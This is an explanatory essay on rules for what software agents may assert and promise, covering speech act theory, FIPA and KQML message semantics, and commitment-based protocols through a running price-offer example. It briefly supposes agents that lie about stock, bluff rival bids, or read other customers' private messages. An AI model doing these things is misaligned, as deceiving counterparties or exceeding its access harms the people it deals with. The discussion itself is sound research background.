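# Constraining what AI agents may assert and commit to when several parties are involved

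## What software agents do when they assert, promise and hold a role

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions and exchanges messages with people or other programs. In those messages it makes claims about the world, promises that someone will do something, and speaks in a role such as seller or assistant. It usually speaks and acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have looked for rules on what an agent may assert and commit to. They began with programs that exchanged messages only with one another, and the question now extends to agents built on large language models, which write ordinary prose to anyone. Most of the concepts come from speech act theory, a part of the philosophy of language.

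### How saying something can be doing something

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin argued that not every statement is a true or false description, because some utterances change the situation they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that nobody can lose ten pounds by saying he is losing them, but someone with the right authority can make a colleague treasurer of a company by telling her she now is. A speech act is an act that a speaker can perform by meaning that he is performing it. Promising, asking, asserting and resigning are speech acts, but convincing is not, because no form of words guarantees that the hearer will be persuaded.

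Austin at first distinguished acts such as promising from statements, but later abandoned the distinction. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle also argued that making a statement is as much an act as making a promise or a bet. On this view, a rule about what a software agent may do also covers its factual claims.

A speech act has a content, which is what the sentence says, and a force, which is how the speaker means it. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" share a content, which the speaker asserts in the first case, asks about in the second and commands in the third. Searle writes this as F(p), where F is the force and p the content. One sentence can also be used with many forces. Harris, Fogal and Moss, in *Speech Acts*, list six things a speaker might be doing with "He should be here by now", among them assigning blame, making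 a threat and lodging a formal complaint. Grammar does not settle which of these the speaker is doing, and philosophers disagree about what does. Austin pointed to social conventions, while Paul Grice pointed to the response that the speaker intends to produce and wants the hearer to recognise as intended.

### One thread and four parties

Suppose a seller's agent, a buyer's agent, the human buyer and a warehouse manager share a message thread. The seller's agent writes to the buyer: "40 units are in stock", "we hold the price at $5,000 until Friday if you confirm by Wednesday" and "a technician will call you tomorrow". It also asks the manager to set the goods aside. The human buyer has told everyone that her agent may confirm orders for her. These messages include an example of each of the four classes in Searle's scheme that matter most in such dealings.

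| Class | What the speaker does | Mental state the act expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Commits himself, more or less strongly, to the truth of something | Belief | "40 units are in stock" |
| Directive | Tries to get the hearer to do something | Want | "Please set the units aside" |
| Commissive | Commits himself to a future course of action | Intention | "We hold the price at $5,000 until Friday if you confirm by Wednesday" |
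| Declaration | Makes something the case by declaring it | None | "I appoint this agent to confirm orders for me" |

Searle called assertives "representatives", and he had a fifth class, expressives, for acts such as thanking and apologizing. The mental state in the third column is the act's sincerity condition. A speaker expresses that state even when he lacks it, which is why "it's snowing, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd.

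Assertives and commissives also differ in what must change when words and world do not match. Searle borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If the detective wrote "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his record by crossing the word out. If the shopper's own list says "bacon" and he comes home with pork chops, he cannot fix the mistake by editing the list. In the thread, the seller's agent can correct a wrong stock figure by sending a new one. But if the seller raises the price on Thursday, after the buyer has confirmed, rewording Monday's message will not put that right.

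### What must hold for a promise or an appointment to come off

Austin called the conditions for a successful speech act its felicity conditions, and he sorted failures by their result. In a misfire, the speaker does not perform the act at all. A passer-by who declares a new name for an ocean liner does not rename it, because he lacks the authority, and someone who offers a bet has not made one until somebody accepts. In an abuse, the speaker performs the act, but it falls short of its standard. For example, someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to has still made a promise.

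What a speaker promises must be in the future and within his control, or at least must not be something both sides can see he cannot do. He must also intend to do it, or the promise is insincere. An appointment depends less on the speaker's state of mind than on an institution with its own rules, such as a company or a court, in which he holds the right position. Searle finds no sincerity condition for a pure declaration, so a buyer who appoints an agent while privately planning to disown it has still appointed it.

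Some rulings have features of both an assertion and a declaration. An umpire who calls a player out makes a claim about what happened on the field. He may be wrong or even lying, but the player is out unless someone overturns the call. Similarly, if the buyer and seller had agreed to treat the warehouse manager's count as final, his "25 units" would fix the number for the deal even if he had miscounted.

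### How the three messages can fail

The stock message can be false, perhaps because the agent read last night's record and fifteen units have left since. That would be a mistake rather than a lie, but the buyer cannot tell which it is, because the difference depends on what the agent took to be true when it wrote. Authority matters less here than elsewhere, since anyone may state a fact without holding an office, but it does matter if the buyer takes the message as the seller's official word. The message also leaves the seller nothing to carry out, unless the buyer reads "in stock" as "available to you". The warehouse may well count units that are already reserved for another customer.

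The price message can go wrong in more ways. If the seller has already decided to charge more on Thursday whatever the buyer does, the message is still a promise, though an insincere one. If the agent had no authority to fix prices, the message may be a misfire, in which case the seller has promised nothing and the buyer has been waiting for no reason. The buyer cannot tell from the thread which of these has happened. The promise may also be impossible to keep, for example because the seller's software reprices everything overnight and the agent cannot switch it off. "Confirm" is ambiguous, since it could mean placing the order or only saying that she is still interested. It is also unclear whether, if she has said nothing by Tuesday, the seller may raise the price that day or the offer still stands until Wednesday.

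"A technician will call you tomorrow" is grammatically a prediction, but the buyer will probably hear a promise. On Searle's definition, the content of a commissive, such as a promise, is a future act of the speaker. Here the technician has to act, but is not in the thread and may never learn of the message. The charitable reading is that the agent promises to make sure somebody calls, which it can do only if it has some way of assigning technicians. If nobody calls, then depending on how the message is read, either the agent made a bad prediction or somebody broke a promise, though it is not obvious who.

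### What a third party adds

Between two parties, the one who receives a promise is normally also the one who relies on it and the one who can release the speaker from it. In a thread of four, these can be different parties. The human buyer reads that 40 units are in stock and cancels an order with another supplier. The warehouse manager reads the price message, treats the sale as nearly certain, and turns another customer away, although the seller's agent was not addressing the manager. Austin used the term "perlocutions" for the effects that speech characteristically aims at, such as persuading someone, and distinguished them from the speech act itself. Reliance is also an effect of the act rather than part of it, but most of the damage from a bad message will come from reliance.

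Other parties may also try to change the words. A speaker can take back a claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the person who received a promise can allow the speaker to retract it. When the warehouse manager writes "make that 25", he contradicts a statement about stock, which anyone with better information may do. When he writes "that price is only good until Thursday", he tries to cut down a promise that the seller made to somebody else, and he probably cannot do that without the buyer's consent. It is less clear what happens when the buyer's agent writes "no need to hold the price". Whether this releases the seller depends on what the human buyer appointed her agent to do, since a power to confirm orders need not include a power to give up favourable terms. A party's standing is its entitlement to create, change, release or enforce a particular commitment, and each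 of the four parties may have a different standing towards the same sentence.

### Agent communication languages

Some of these misreadings would disappear if every message carried a label for its force. An agent communication language provides such labels through a standard set of message types for software agents, each with a defined meaning. Two such standards shaped the field. The first, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), came out of a research programme on knowledge sharing that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and other US government bodies supported from about 1990. A draft *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) was issued in June 1993. *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou and Finin) gives a typical exchange, in which one agent sends an *ask-one* message with the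 content (PRICE IBM ?price) and a stock server replies with a *tell* message containing (PRICE IBM 114). The type gives the force, and the content can be in any language that both agents can process. The second standard, FIPA-ACL, kept this separation of force from content. It came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body that began work in 1996, whose *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) standardised 22 message types.

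None of FIPA's 22 communicative acts is called "promise" or "appoint". If the buyer's agent had requested a fixed price, the seller's agent could have answered with *agree*, which FIPA defines as informing the receiver that the sender intends to do something once a given condition holds. FIPA defines *inform* separately, in terms of what the sender believes. Theories of agent communication differ on whether telling someone of an intention binds the sender. An agent can also send a correctly formed *agree* about a price it has no power to set, because the label does not give it authority.

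Agents built on language models can do without labels. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares a buyer's agent that sends a formal request for a price with one that writes "Find out how much item 66A costs!" and leaves the shop's agent to infer that this is a request. The paper counts the flexibility of free text as an advantage, but notes that free text is also ambiguous and makes it easier to hide malicious content in a message.

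### Specifying, enforcing and verifying

A rule might forbid a seller's agent to promise a price without the sales manager's approval. Specifying the rule means writing it precisely enough to apply, for instance by deciding whether a price that stands for one hour counts as a promise, or whether one approval also covers the next customer. Enforcing it means getting the agent to comply, either by stopping a forbidden message before it reaches the buyer or by imposing a penalty afterwards. Verifying means establishing what a message meant, including whether "we hold the price" was a promise and whether the agent that sent it intended to keep it.

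Succeeding at one of these tasks does not ensure success at the others. A filter can block every message containing the word "promise" and still miss a commitment worded as "we hold the price". A buyer and seller may agree that the agent made a promise but have no way to enforce it. Verification is also harder for some questions than for others. Counting the units on the shelves shows whether 40 are in stock, but not whether the agent believed they were.

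Bădică and colleagues explain that designers of older multi-agent systems handled the writing of norms and their enforcement separately. A designer wrote the norm in formal logic, for example as an obligation on agent A to pay a fee if it enters a park. Monitoring agents could then fine or exclude offenders, or the other agents could impose sanctions themselves. With language models, the designer usually puts the norm in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and relies on the model's training to make it comply. The same sentence therefore serves as the rule and as a large part of its enforcement. Verification is also harder because, in the judgement of Bădică and colleagues, it is practically impossible to know how a concept such as "harm" or "privacy" is represented inside the model.

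### Five views on where the rule belongs

Researchers and lawyers have based rules about what agents may say on different things. One view bases them on the speaker's mind, so that an agent may assert only what it believes and promise only what it intends to do. A rival view bases them on public commitments, so that a message is judged by the obligations it publicly creates between the parties, regardless of the agent's internal state. Under a third view, drawn from the theory of argument, an agent may say only what it can defend with reasons when challenged. Under the institutional view, words count when an institution's rules give the speaker a role and, with it, the power to create official facts by speaking. Under the liability view, the principal answers for what the agent says and bears the consequences if the words turn out to be false or the promise empty.

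## The view that meaning lies in the speaker's beliefs and intentions

Whether a false stock figure is a mistake or a lie depends on what the agent believed when it wrote it. The buyer has reason to care about the difference, because a better data feed would prevent the mistake but not the lie. A lie can even turn out to be true by luck, if an agent that believes there are 25 units writes "40 units are in stock" just as 15 more arrive. The buyer would still be unwise to trust that agent next time.

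Intentions matter for a different reason. They help the listener predict what the speaker will do. When the buyer reads "we hold the price at $5,000 until Friday if you confirm by Wednesday", she has to decide whether to stop looking for other suppliers. If she knows that the seller intends to hold the price, she can predict how it will act in situations the message does not mention, such as when its costs rise on Tuesday. A record of what the seller owes her would help her complain afterwards, but would be less useful for predicting what the seller will do.

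In *Speech acts, commitment and multi-agent communication*, Kibble (2006) calls the approach that attributes beliefs and intentions to artificial agents "mentalistic" and treats it as standard.

### From a theory of planning to a standard

The approach grew out of research on automatic planning, in which a program represents each action by the conditions it needs, the effects it has and the steps that produce them. In 1979 Cohen and Perrault applied this scheme to speech. They treated informing someone as an action like moving a box, except that its conditions and effects concern what the speaker and hearer believe and want. They also noted that people who communicate want others to recognise their plans, and may try to make those plans easier to recognise.

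In *Speech Acts and Rationality*, Cohen and Levesque argued that a theory need not treat speech acts as basic. They derived Searle's conditions on requesting from general principles of rational action and a Gricean account of imperatives. Their theory distinguishes true requests from insincere or joking imperatives. In *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory*, they also explained why "I request you ..." is a request while "I lie to you that p" defeats itself, because a speaker who announces a lie reveals the disbelief that the lie was supposed to hide.

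In the 1990s, researchers at France Télécom built these ideas into a system called ARTIMIS and demonstrated it on a laboratory version of a directory of telephone services. Its communication language was Arcol. Sadek, Bretier and Panaget, in *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, describe the underlying logic as similar in many respects to Cohen and Levesque's. In Arcol, an agent may inform another that p only if it believes p, believes that the other does not, and intends the other to come to believe it. Sadek and colleagues offered Arcol to FIPA as a more exact alternative to KQML, whose message types had only loose English definitions. For instance, an agent could use KQML to deny an earlier *tell* without making clear whether it had never sent the message or did not believe the content. FIPA adopted Arcol's model with small changes.

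### What FIPA's *inform* requires

For an agent i that informs an agent j that p, FIPA gives a precondition and an intended effect:

- Precondition: `B_i p ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j p ∨ Uif_j p)`
- Intended effect: `B_j p`

`B_i p` means that i believes p. `Bif_j p` means that j believes either p or its negation, and `Uif_j p` means that j is unsure but leans one way. In words, i believes p, i does not believe that j already has a view on p, and the message is meant to make j believe p. The sender need not find out what the receiver thinks, but it must not tell the receiver p if it believes the receiver already has a view on p.

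When the seller's agent informs the buyer that 40 units are in stock, it must therefore believe the figure and must not already think that the buyer has an opinion about it. The buyer may conclude that the agent believes the figure and wants her to believe it too. FIPA notes that whether she does believe it depends on how far she trusts the agent's sincerity and reliability. If the agent thinks she is leaning towards 40 but unsure, it should use a different act, *confirm*. The manager who writes "make that 25" to someone who believes the higher figure is partly performing a *disconfirm*. Sadek and colleagues chose the conditions so that at most one of these three acts is available for a given purpose, so a planning program does not have to choose between them.

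FIPA makes the sender's belief a precondition for informing. On a strict reading, an agent that sends "40 units are in stock" while believing there are 25 has not informed anyone. This makes a lie what Austin called a misfire, although he would have classed it as an abuse. The strongest argument for the mental view was that it explains what is wrong with lying, yet the view's best-known definition of informing does not clearly account for lies. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but puts such cases outside the scope of the standard.

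The definitions do help when one party passes on another's words. If the warehouse manager asks the seller's agent to tell the buyer that 40 units are in stock, FIPA distinguishes two ways to pass this on. In "strong" proxying, the agent sends its own *inform*, so it must itself believe the figure. In "weak" proxying, it reports only that the manager wants the buyer informed. A buyer who knows which kind of message she received can tell whether the seller's agent is vouching for the figure.

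### Requests and promises from the same parts

The intended effect of a FIPA *request* is that the receiver performs an action. The sender must believe that the receiver is the one who would perform it, and must not believe that the receiver already intends to. It must also meet any conditions the action places on the sender's state of mind. When the seller's agent asks the manager to set the units aside, these conditions apply only to the agent, and FIPA leaves the manager free to ignore the request. Sadek and colleagues had proposed a stronger "minimal cooperativeness" protocol, under which an agent that recognises another agent's intention must adopt it unless it has an objection.

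FIPA also builds promises out of *inform*. The *propose* act best fits the price message. Its sender informs the receiver that the sender will intend to do something if the receiver comes to intend the sender to do it and a stated condition holds. The seller's agent thus makes a claim about what the seller will intend once the buyer confirms.

Suppose the buyer confirms on Tuesday and the seller gets a better offer on Thursday. In FIPA's logic, an intention lasts until the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or that it cannot. A seller that abandons the price simply because it prefers the new offer departs from this model of a rational agent, but a pessimistic seller that quickly decides the goal is out of reach does not. The definition gives the buyer no claim against either seller, because Monday's message was sincere when the agent sent it. FIPA does use the word "commitment"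 for a request that an agent agrees to carry out later, but that commitment ends when the agent "decides that it can no longer honour" it and sends a refusal.

In *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics* (2005), Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings found more technical faults in these definitions. FIPA's *propose* ties the seller's intention to what the buyer actually intends. The seller may not know this, so they tied it to what the seller believes the buyer intends. They also pointed out that an agent could send FIPA's *accept-proposal* when nobody had proposed anything, or even after a refusal. In their version, the sender must believe that there is a proposal to accept.

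### Making the acts executable

A definition of meaning based on belief needs a definition of belief in a program to be of much use to a programmer. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) provided one for the language AgentSpeak in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language*. An AgentSpeak agent consists of a list of beliefs, which are simple logical facts, and a library of plans. Events such as a new belief, a new goal or an incoming message can trigger a plan. The agent believes that 40 units are in stock if the corresponding fact follows from its list. The semantics also specifies how each incoming message changes the agent's recorded mental state. The agent's response to the message then depends on its plans and circumstances.

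This makes the theory precise but ties it to one language. The theory also concentrates on the receiver. An AgentSpeak agent sends a message whenever a plan it is executing contains one, and a programmer normally writes the plans. The programmer can therefore write a plan that announces 40 units whatever the belief list contains. Unlike with other software, someone with access to the agent can compare the message with the list and find the lie.

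JADE is a software platform for building agents that exchange FIPA messages. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that the platform itself did not explicitly take the meaning of those messages into account. At its basic level, the add-on prevents errors such as an *inform* whose content is an action instead of a statement, but this check does not detect a lie in a well-formed message.

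### Singh's objections

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that the mental approach in effect supposes that agents can read each other's minds. In his example, an agent called Avi sends another agent, Bob, the message inform(raining). To check whether Avi has complied with the definition, an observer must find out whether Avi believes that it is raining. If that means having the word "raining" in a data structure labelled "beliefs", most practical programs fail because they have no such structure. Two programs with identical belief structures may also act so differently that it is doubtful whether they believe the same thing. If no particular structure is necessary, anyone can claim anything about Avi's beliefs. Compliance then depends on what the designer writes in the documentation, where a comment reading "This program is correct" would be enough.

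FIPA's 2002 text supports Singh's objection. In it, FIPA allows an agent's goals and intentions to be explicit, or to be implicit in the programming assumptions of a simple database agent, and concedes that it has not solved how to test whether an agent conforms. Vieira and colleagues also accept the objection, which they credit to both Singh and Michael Wooldridge. Their example is old software inside a wrapper that sends FIPA messages, where nobody can say exactly when the software believes something.

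One reply is that designers can inspect their own agents, and Singh himself allowed them to use beliefs and intentions for that purpose. A seller that logs what its agent read before each message can check whether 40 was the figure on the record. The buyer could check too if the seller gave her access to the log. People cannot read minds, yet they distinguish many lies from mistakes using similar evidence. But a buyer who faces a stranger's closed program can see only the messages. Singh's objection is therefore strong if the definition is used as a standard between strangers, but much weaker if it is used as a design rule within one company.

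Singh also objected that a language built on sincerity is unusable where nobody can take sincerity for granted, as in electronic commerce and in negotiation generally. This is partly too strong, because a FIPA agent can refuse to reveal its lowest price, and negotiators can achieve a lot by keeping quiet. The definition does exclude bluffs, such as claiming a rival bid that does not exist. The main problem is that FIPA entitles the receiver of a message to assume that the sender met the lasting preconditions. A buyer's agent that made this assumption would believe that even dishonest sellers were sincere. Arcol's cooperativeness protocol suits a telephone service that exists only to help the caller, but it is a poor fit for a haggling seller.

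Paurobally and colleagues answer by taking sincerity and trust out of the meaning of each message and stating them as separate assumptions, which a designer can drop for uncooperative settings. Without these assumptions, however, their *inform* conveys only the sender's intention that the receiver believe something. A buyer who drops them learns from "40 units are in stock" only that the seller wants her to think so. The formal proofs also depend on such assumptions. They prove that the contract net, a protocol in which a manager invites bids for a task, always ends, but the proof uses an axiom that agents who receive a message will reply.

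In Singh's most concrete example, Avi is ending a negotiation and wants to say "Okay, so the price is $5" to Bob, who has already agreed to that price. Arcol forbids the message because Avi knows that Bob already believes it. FIPA's version doesn't allow it either. *Inform* requires that Avi not think Bob has a view on the price, *confirm* requires that Avi think Bob is unsure, and *disconfirm* is for contradicting him. FIPA explains that if the sender knows the receiver already believes something, "there is no need for further action".

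In this case, Paurobally and colleagues weaken the conditions by deleting the requirement about what the receiver already knows. They argue that it belongs to human conversation and need not govern every exchange between programs. Without it, Avi may repeat the price. They also point out that repeating an *inform* changes neither party's beliefs about its content. This is correct and rather damaging to the mental view. Avi repeats the price to close the negotiation formally, so that neither side can reopen it, and a theory that describes messages only by their effects on belief cannot describe that purpose. Singh concluded that the meaning of a message should rest on public social commitments.

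### Training the speaker to be honest

Agents built on language models usually write free text, so their developers have no *inform* to attach a sincerity condition to. They can instead train the model to be honest, without constraining individual messages. The AI company Anthropic sets out such a rule in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, for example to generate and rank sample responses. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and express exactly as much confidence as it has. Anthropic rules out even white lies. Honesty is not among the document's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

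The core of Anthropic's rule is the first half of FIPA's *inform*, which requires the speaker to believe what it says. The rule drops FIPA's condition about what the hearer already knows, so a model may repeat a price. Anthropic also goes further than FIPA by forbidding true statements meant to mislead. Suppose 40 units are on the shelves and other customers have reserved 30 of them. An agent that writes "40 units are in stock" believes what it says, so it satisfies FIPA's sincerity condition. But it breaks Anthropic's rule if it chose those words to make the buyer think she could have all 40.

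The rule covers only sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay or playing a part in a role-play that the user has set up does not count as lying. Someone still has to judge whether an utterance is a sincere assertion before applying the rule, and in a sales thread it can be hard to tell advertising copy from a factual claim. Anthropic says that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. A seller's agent that follows this may keep its lowest price to itself but may not invent a rival bidder. This partly answers Singh's objection, since it requires one's own agent to be sincere without assuming that other agents are.

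His question about Avi is harder to answer for a language model, because a model has no list of beliefs to consult and researchers are still working on ways to read its beliefs from its internal activity. Training makes honest answers more likely but does not guarantee them. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods are imperfect and that a model may not turn out as the constitution describes. Even if training worked perfectly, an honest agent could misstate what is in stock because it read last night's record, or sincerely promise a price that the seller's software changes overnight.

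## The view that meaning lies in public commitments

A person who raises a hand at an auction makes a bid, even if she only meant to wave to a friend. Singh gives this example in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, along with one from online shopping, where pressing "submit" authorises a credit card charge whatever the customer believed or intended. In both cases convention determines what the act means, and other people can see whether it took place. Singh therefore proposed defining a message by the obligations it publicly creates between the parties.

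On this view, a seller who offers to hold a price owes the buyer the same thing whether or not he means it. If he was sincere on Monday but changed his mind on Thursday, a definition based on commitments gives the buyer a claim against him, which FIPA's definition did not.

### What a commitment consists of

A social commitment has four parts, which Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, write in this order:

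`C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)`

The debtor commits to the creditor that if the condition holds, the outcome will hold. The seller's price message becomes:

`C(seller, buyer, buyer confirms by Wednesday, price stays at $5,000 until Friday)`

Whoever writes this down has to settle what the English left open. Suppose "confirm" means sending a message saying she wants the price held, and both deadlines fall at the end of the day.

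Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, describe what can then happen. The commitment is conditional until the buyer confirms. It then becomes detached, which means the seller owes the outcome outright. He satisfies the commitment by keeping the price until Friday and violates it by raising the price earlier. If the buyer never confirms, the seller does nothing wrong by raising the price, and the commitment expires if he does. If he keeps the price anyway, he still satisfies the commitment.

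Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, define six operations on commitments and say who may perform each.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins |
| Discharge | Debtor | The debtor brings about the outcome, and the commitment ends |
| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws, usually taking on another commitment in compensation |
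| Release | Creditor | The creditor gives up the claim |
| Delegate | Debtor | Another agent becomes the debtor |
| Assign | Creditor | Another agent becomes the creditor |

A promise seems worth little if the debtor can cancel it at will. Yolum and Singh leave it to each field of business to restrict cancelling, and Singh calls such restrictions metacommitments because they are commitments about commitments. A second commitment that takes effect if the debtor violates the first can also protect the creditor. In an example from *Agent Communication*, a merchant owes the customer a discount on her next purchase if she pays for an item and he does not deliver it. If he also refuses the discount, she may have to turn to an outside authority, such as a court.

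Public commitments do not ensure that agents do what they promised. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), a collection of position statements by nine researchers, Frank Dignum objected that the relation between an agent's commitments and its behaviour is not well defined, so moving from beliefs to commitments only shifts the problem. Chopra replied that a commitment defines what others may expect, and that its main value is that others can use it to tell when an agent has failed to comply. An institution may then punish the agent, warn it or do nothing, but it needs the commitment in order to judge. This is a good answer for an institution, but it is less helpful to a buyer who needs the goods on Friday. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents keep their promises.

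### Committing someone else

Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti also treat a message as creating a commitment between speaker and hearer. In their version, no agent can directly commit another. When the seller's agent asks the warehouse manager to set 40 units aside, the manager owes nothing until he accepts. Likewise, if "a technician will call you tomorrow" is a promise, it binds only the seller.

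Singh's treatment of requests is less clear on this point. His formula represents a request as a commitment by the receiver, but he explains that the sender only expects the receiver to take it on. The sender also vouches to the group in which both are dealing that the receiver has already committed to accepting such requests. If the warehouse has a standing agreement to reserve goods for the seller's agent, the request alone commits the warehouse. Otherwise, the warehouse is committed only if the manager accepts the request.

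In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh list it as a design error for one agent to make a commitment on another's behalf. In their example, a shop, EBook, promises Alice that another shop, BookWorld, will supply a book for $12. They recommend that BookWorld agree in advance to accept EBook's instructions and then make its own commitment to Alice.

The 2002 definition of delegation falls short of this standard. In Yolum and Singh's rules, the debtor's act alone ends its own commitment and puts another agent in its place. The seller could pass the price promise to a reseller who had never heard of it, and the buyer would lose her claim on the seller without agreeing to the change. In Chopra and Singh's 2009 version, a delegation is an instruction to the new debtor, who must then send the creditor a commitment of its own. The original debtor also remains bound unless it separately cancels.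 Once the reseller commits, the buyer can therefore hold both the reseller and the seller to the price.

### Three claims in one message

Singh kept sincerity as part of a message's meaning. He adopted the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a speaker makes three claims with every communication: that it is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in making it. The listener can challenge each claim. Singh turned the claims into three commitments, at levels he calls objective, subjective and practical.

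| Level | inform(x, y, p) | promise(x, y, p) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | `C(x, y, p)` | `C(x, y, RFp)` |
| Subjective | `C(x, y, xBp)` | `C(x, y, xIFp)` |
| Practical | `C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇝ p)` | `C(x, G, promise(x, y, p) ⇝ RFp)` |

These formulas have no separate place for a condition. `RFp` means that p will in fact come about, `xBp` that x believes p, and `xIFp` that x intends p to come about. `G` is the group, and the arrow means that, in this situation and similar ones, the right-hand side holds whenever the left-hand side does. A speaker who informs therefore commits to the statement being true, to believing it, and to having reason to know it. A speaker who promises commits to the result, to intending it, and to being able to make it happen.

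An agent that misstates the stock level because it read last night's record has kept its commitment to be sincere, but it has broken its commitment to the truth and probably its commitment to have good grounds. A liar whose figure happens to be true has kept only the commitment to the truth. Singh's semantics also covers Avi's repeated price, which commits him whatever Bob already believes.

The three levels differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone with access to the warehouse can count the units. For the practical claim, Singh appeals to an authority within the group, such as an elected leader. Sincerity is the hardest to check, for the reasons Singh gave against the mental view. An observer may catch the agent in a contradiction, but Singh concedes that the subjective level is of no use between strangers.

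An insincere promise therefore looks the same as a sincere one until the seller breaks it. A seller who planned on Monday to raise the price on Thursday has the same record as one who decided to do so only on Thursday. In both cases the buyer has a claim but gets no warning. A history of broken commitments would help her choose a supplier next time, but that history exists only after other buyers have lost money.

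Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, in the 2011 collection by Chopra and colleagues, doubt that an assertion is a commitment at all. They compare the sense in which a statement ought to be true with "The meat ought to be ready", said of meat that has been in the oven for 90 minutes. The speaker means only that one would expect the meat to be ready if things are working properly, so nobody has an obligation. Singh answered that they had considered only practical commitments, which are commitments to do something, and had overlooked dialectical ones, in which a speaker stakes a claim. This distinction is useful for the stock message, because the seller who sends it owes the buyer no further action, but the buyer may still hold the seller to the figure.

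### Letting agents vary the order of messages

Software engineers often specify a protocol as a fixed set of allowed message sequences. Yolum and Singh's example is NetBill, a protocol for selling goods over the internet. In its standard order, the customer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, the merchant delivers the encrypted goods, the customer sends a payment order, and the merchant sends a receipt containing the decryption key. A merchant who sends an unrequested quote as an advertisement breaks this sequence, even though doing so harms nobody.

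Yolum and Singh instead specify what each message does to the parties' commitments. A quote commits the merchant to deliver if the customer promises to pay, and to send the receipt if she pays. An acceptance commits the customer to pay if she receives the goods. The parties may send these messages in any order that makes sense. For example, the merchant can send encrypted software first, as a trial version. Sending it commits him to supply the key if the customer pays. If she ignores it, she owes nothing, because only she can commit herself to pay.

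A program can also work out suitable sequences of actions. Yolum and Singh gave a planning program the goal of a state in which the merchant has delivered the software and the customer has committed to pay. It found two routes. In one, the merchant quotes, the customer accepts and the merchant delivers. In the other, the customer accepts without waiting for a quote and the merchant delivers.

For Yolum and Singh, a run of the protocol is complete when no unconditional commitment remains open. If the exchange stops after the customer accepts a quote, the merchant still owes the goods, and an observer can tell this from the messages without seeing anyone's code. Someone must still decide when the run is over, since a merchant who has not delivered may only be slow. The price offer avoids this problem because it contains its own deadlines.

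Jamal Bentahar, another contributor to the 2011 collection, objects that settling every commitment is only part of compliance. An agent can keep its promises by forbidden means, or break a rule it never promised to follow. A seller might hold the price at $5,000 as promised and still read another customer's private messages.

### The price offer from Monday to Friday

Each case below begins on Monday, when the seller sends the offer and so creates the conditional commitment.

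| Case | Message or event | State of the commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed in time | Tuesday: the buyer confirms | Detached: the seller owes the price outright |
| | Friday ends with the price at $5,000 | Satisfied |
| Confirmed, then broken | Tuesday: the buyer confirms | Detached |
| | Thursday: the seller raises the price | Violated |
| Confirmed late | Wednesday ends without a confirmation | Expired, unless the seller keeps the price anyway |
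| | Thursday: the buyer confirms | No change |
| Withdrawn | Tuesday: the seller withdraws the offer | Cancelled |
| | Wednesday: the buyer confirms | No change |
| Released | Tuesday: the buyer confirms | Detached |
| | Wednesday: the buyer writes "no need to hold the price" | Released |

The late confirmation cannot revive the offer, because only the debtor can create a commitment. It may still be useful to the seller, who now knows the buyer is interested and can make her a new offer.

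In the withdrawn case, the seller acts before the buyer has confirmed. Under the 2009 rules, withdrawing the offer after she has confirmed would have no effect. Chopra and Singh call one commitment stronger than another if it requires no more of the creditor, here the buyer, and gives her no less. A commitment to hold the price outright is therefore stronger than a commitment to hold it if she confirms, and cancelling a weaker commitment leaves a stronger one in force. The seller would have to cancel the outright commitment itself, and a protocol could make him pay compensation for doing so.

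Similarly, only the buyer, or her agent if it has the standing, can release the outright commitment. There has been an experiment on who may release a promise.

### When the two records differ

The table assumes that both parties see each message as soon as it is sent. Real networks have delays, so messages can cross. Suppose that on Tuesday the buyer's confirmation takes an hour to arrive.

| Time | Event | Buyer's record | Seller's record |
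|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The buyer sends her confirmation | The seller owes the price outright | The offer is open |
| 10:20 | The seller withdraws the offer, and the buyer receives this at once | The seller owes the price outright | The offer is cancelled |
| 11:00 | The confirmation reaches the seller | The seller owes the price outright | The offer is cancelled |

Both agents have behaved properly and agree on what every message means, but the buyer thinks the withdrawal came too late and the seller thinks the confirmation did. Chopra and Singh call such agents misaligned because the creditor counts on a commitment that the debtor does not recognise.

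To repair this, the protocol must specify in advance which message takes precedence. If confirmations do, a seller who receives one after withdrawing must send a new message creating the outright commitment. If withdrawals do, a buyer who receives one after confirming must send a release. Once that message arrives, the two records agree. Chopra and Singh see no general reason to prefer either rule. For this offer, the first rule seems fairer, since the seller chose to keep the offer open until Wednesday and the buyer may already have turned down another supplier.

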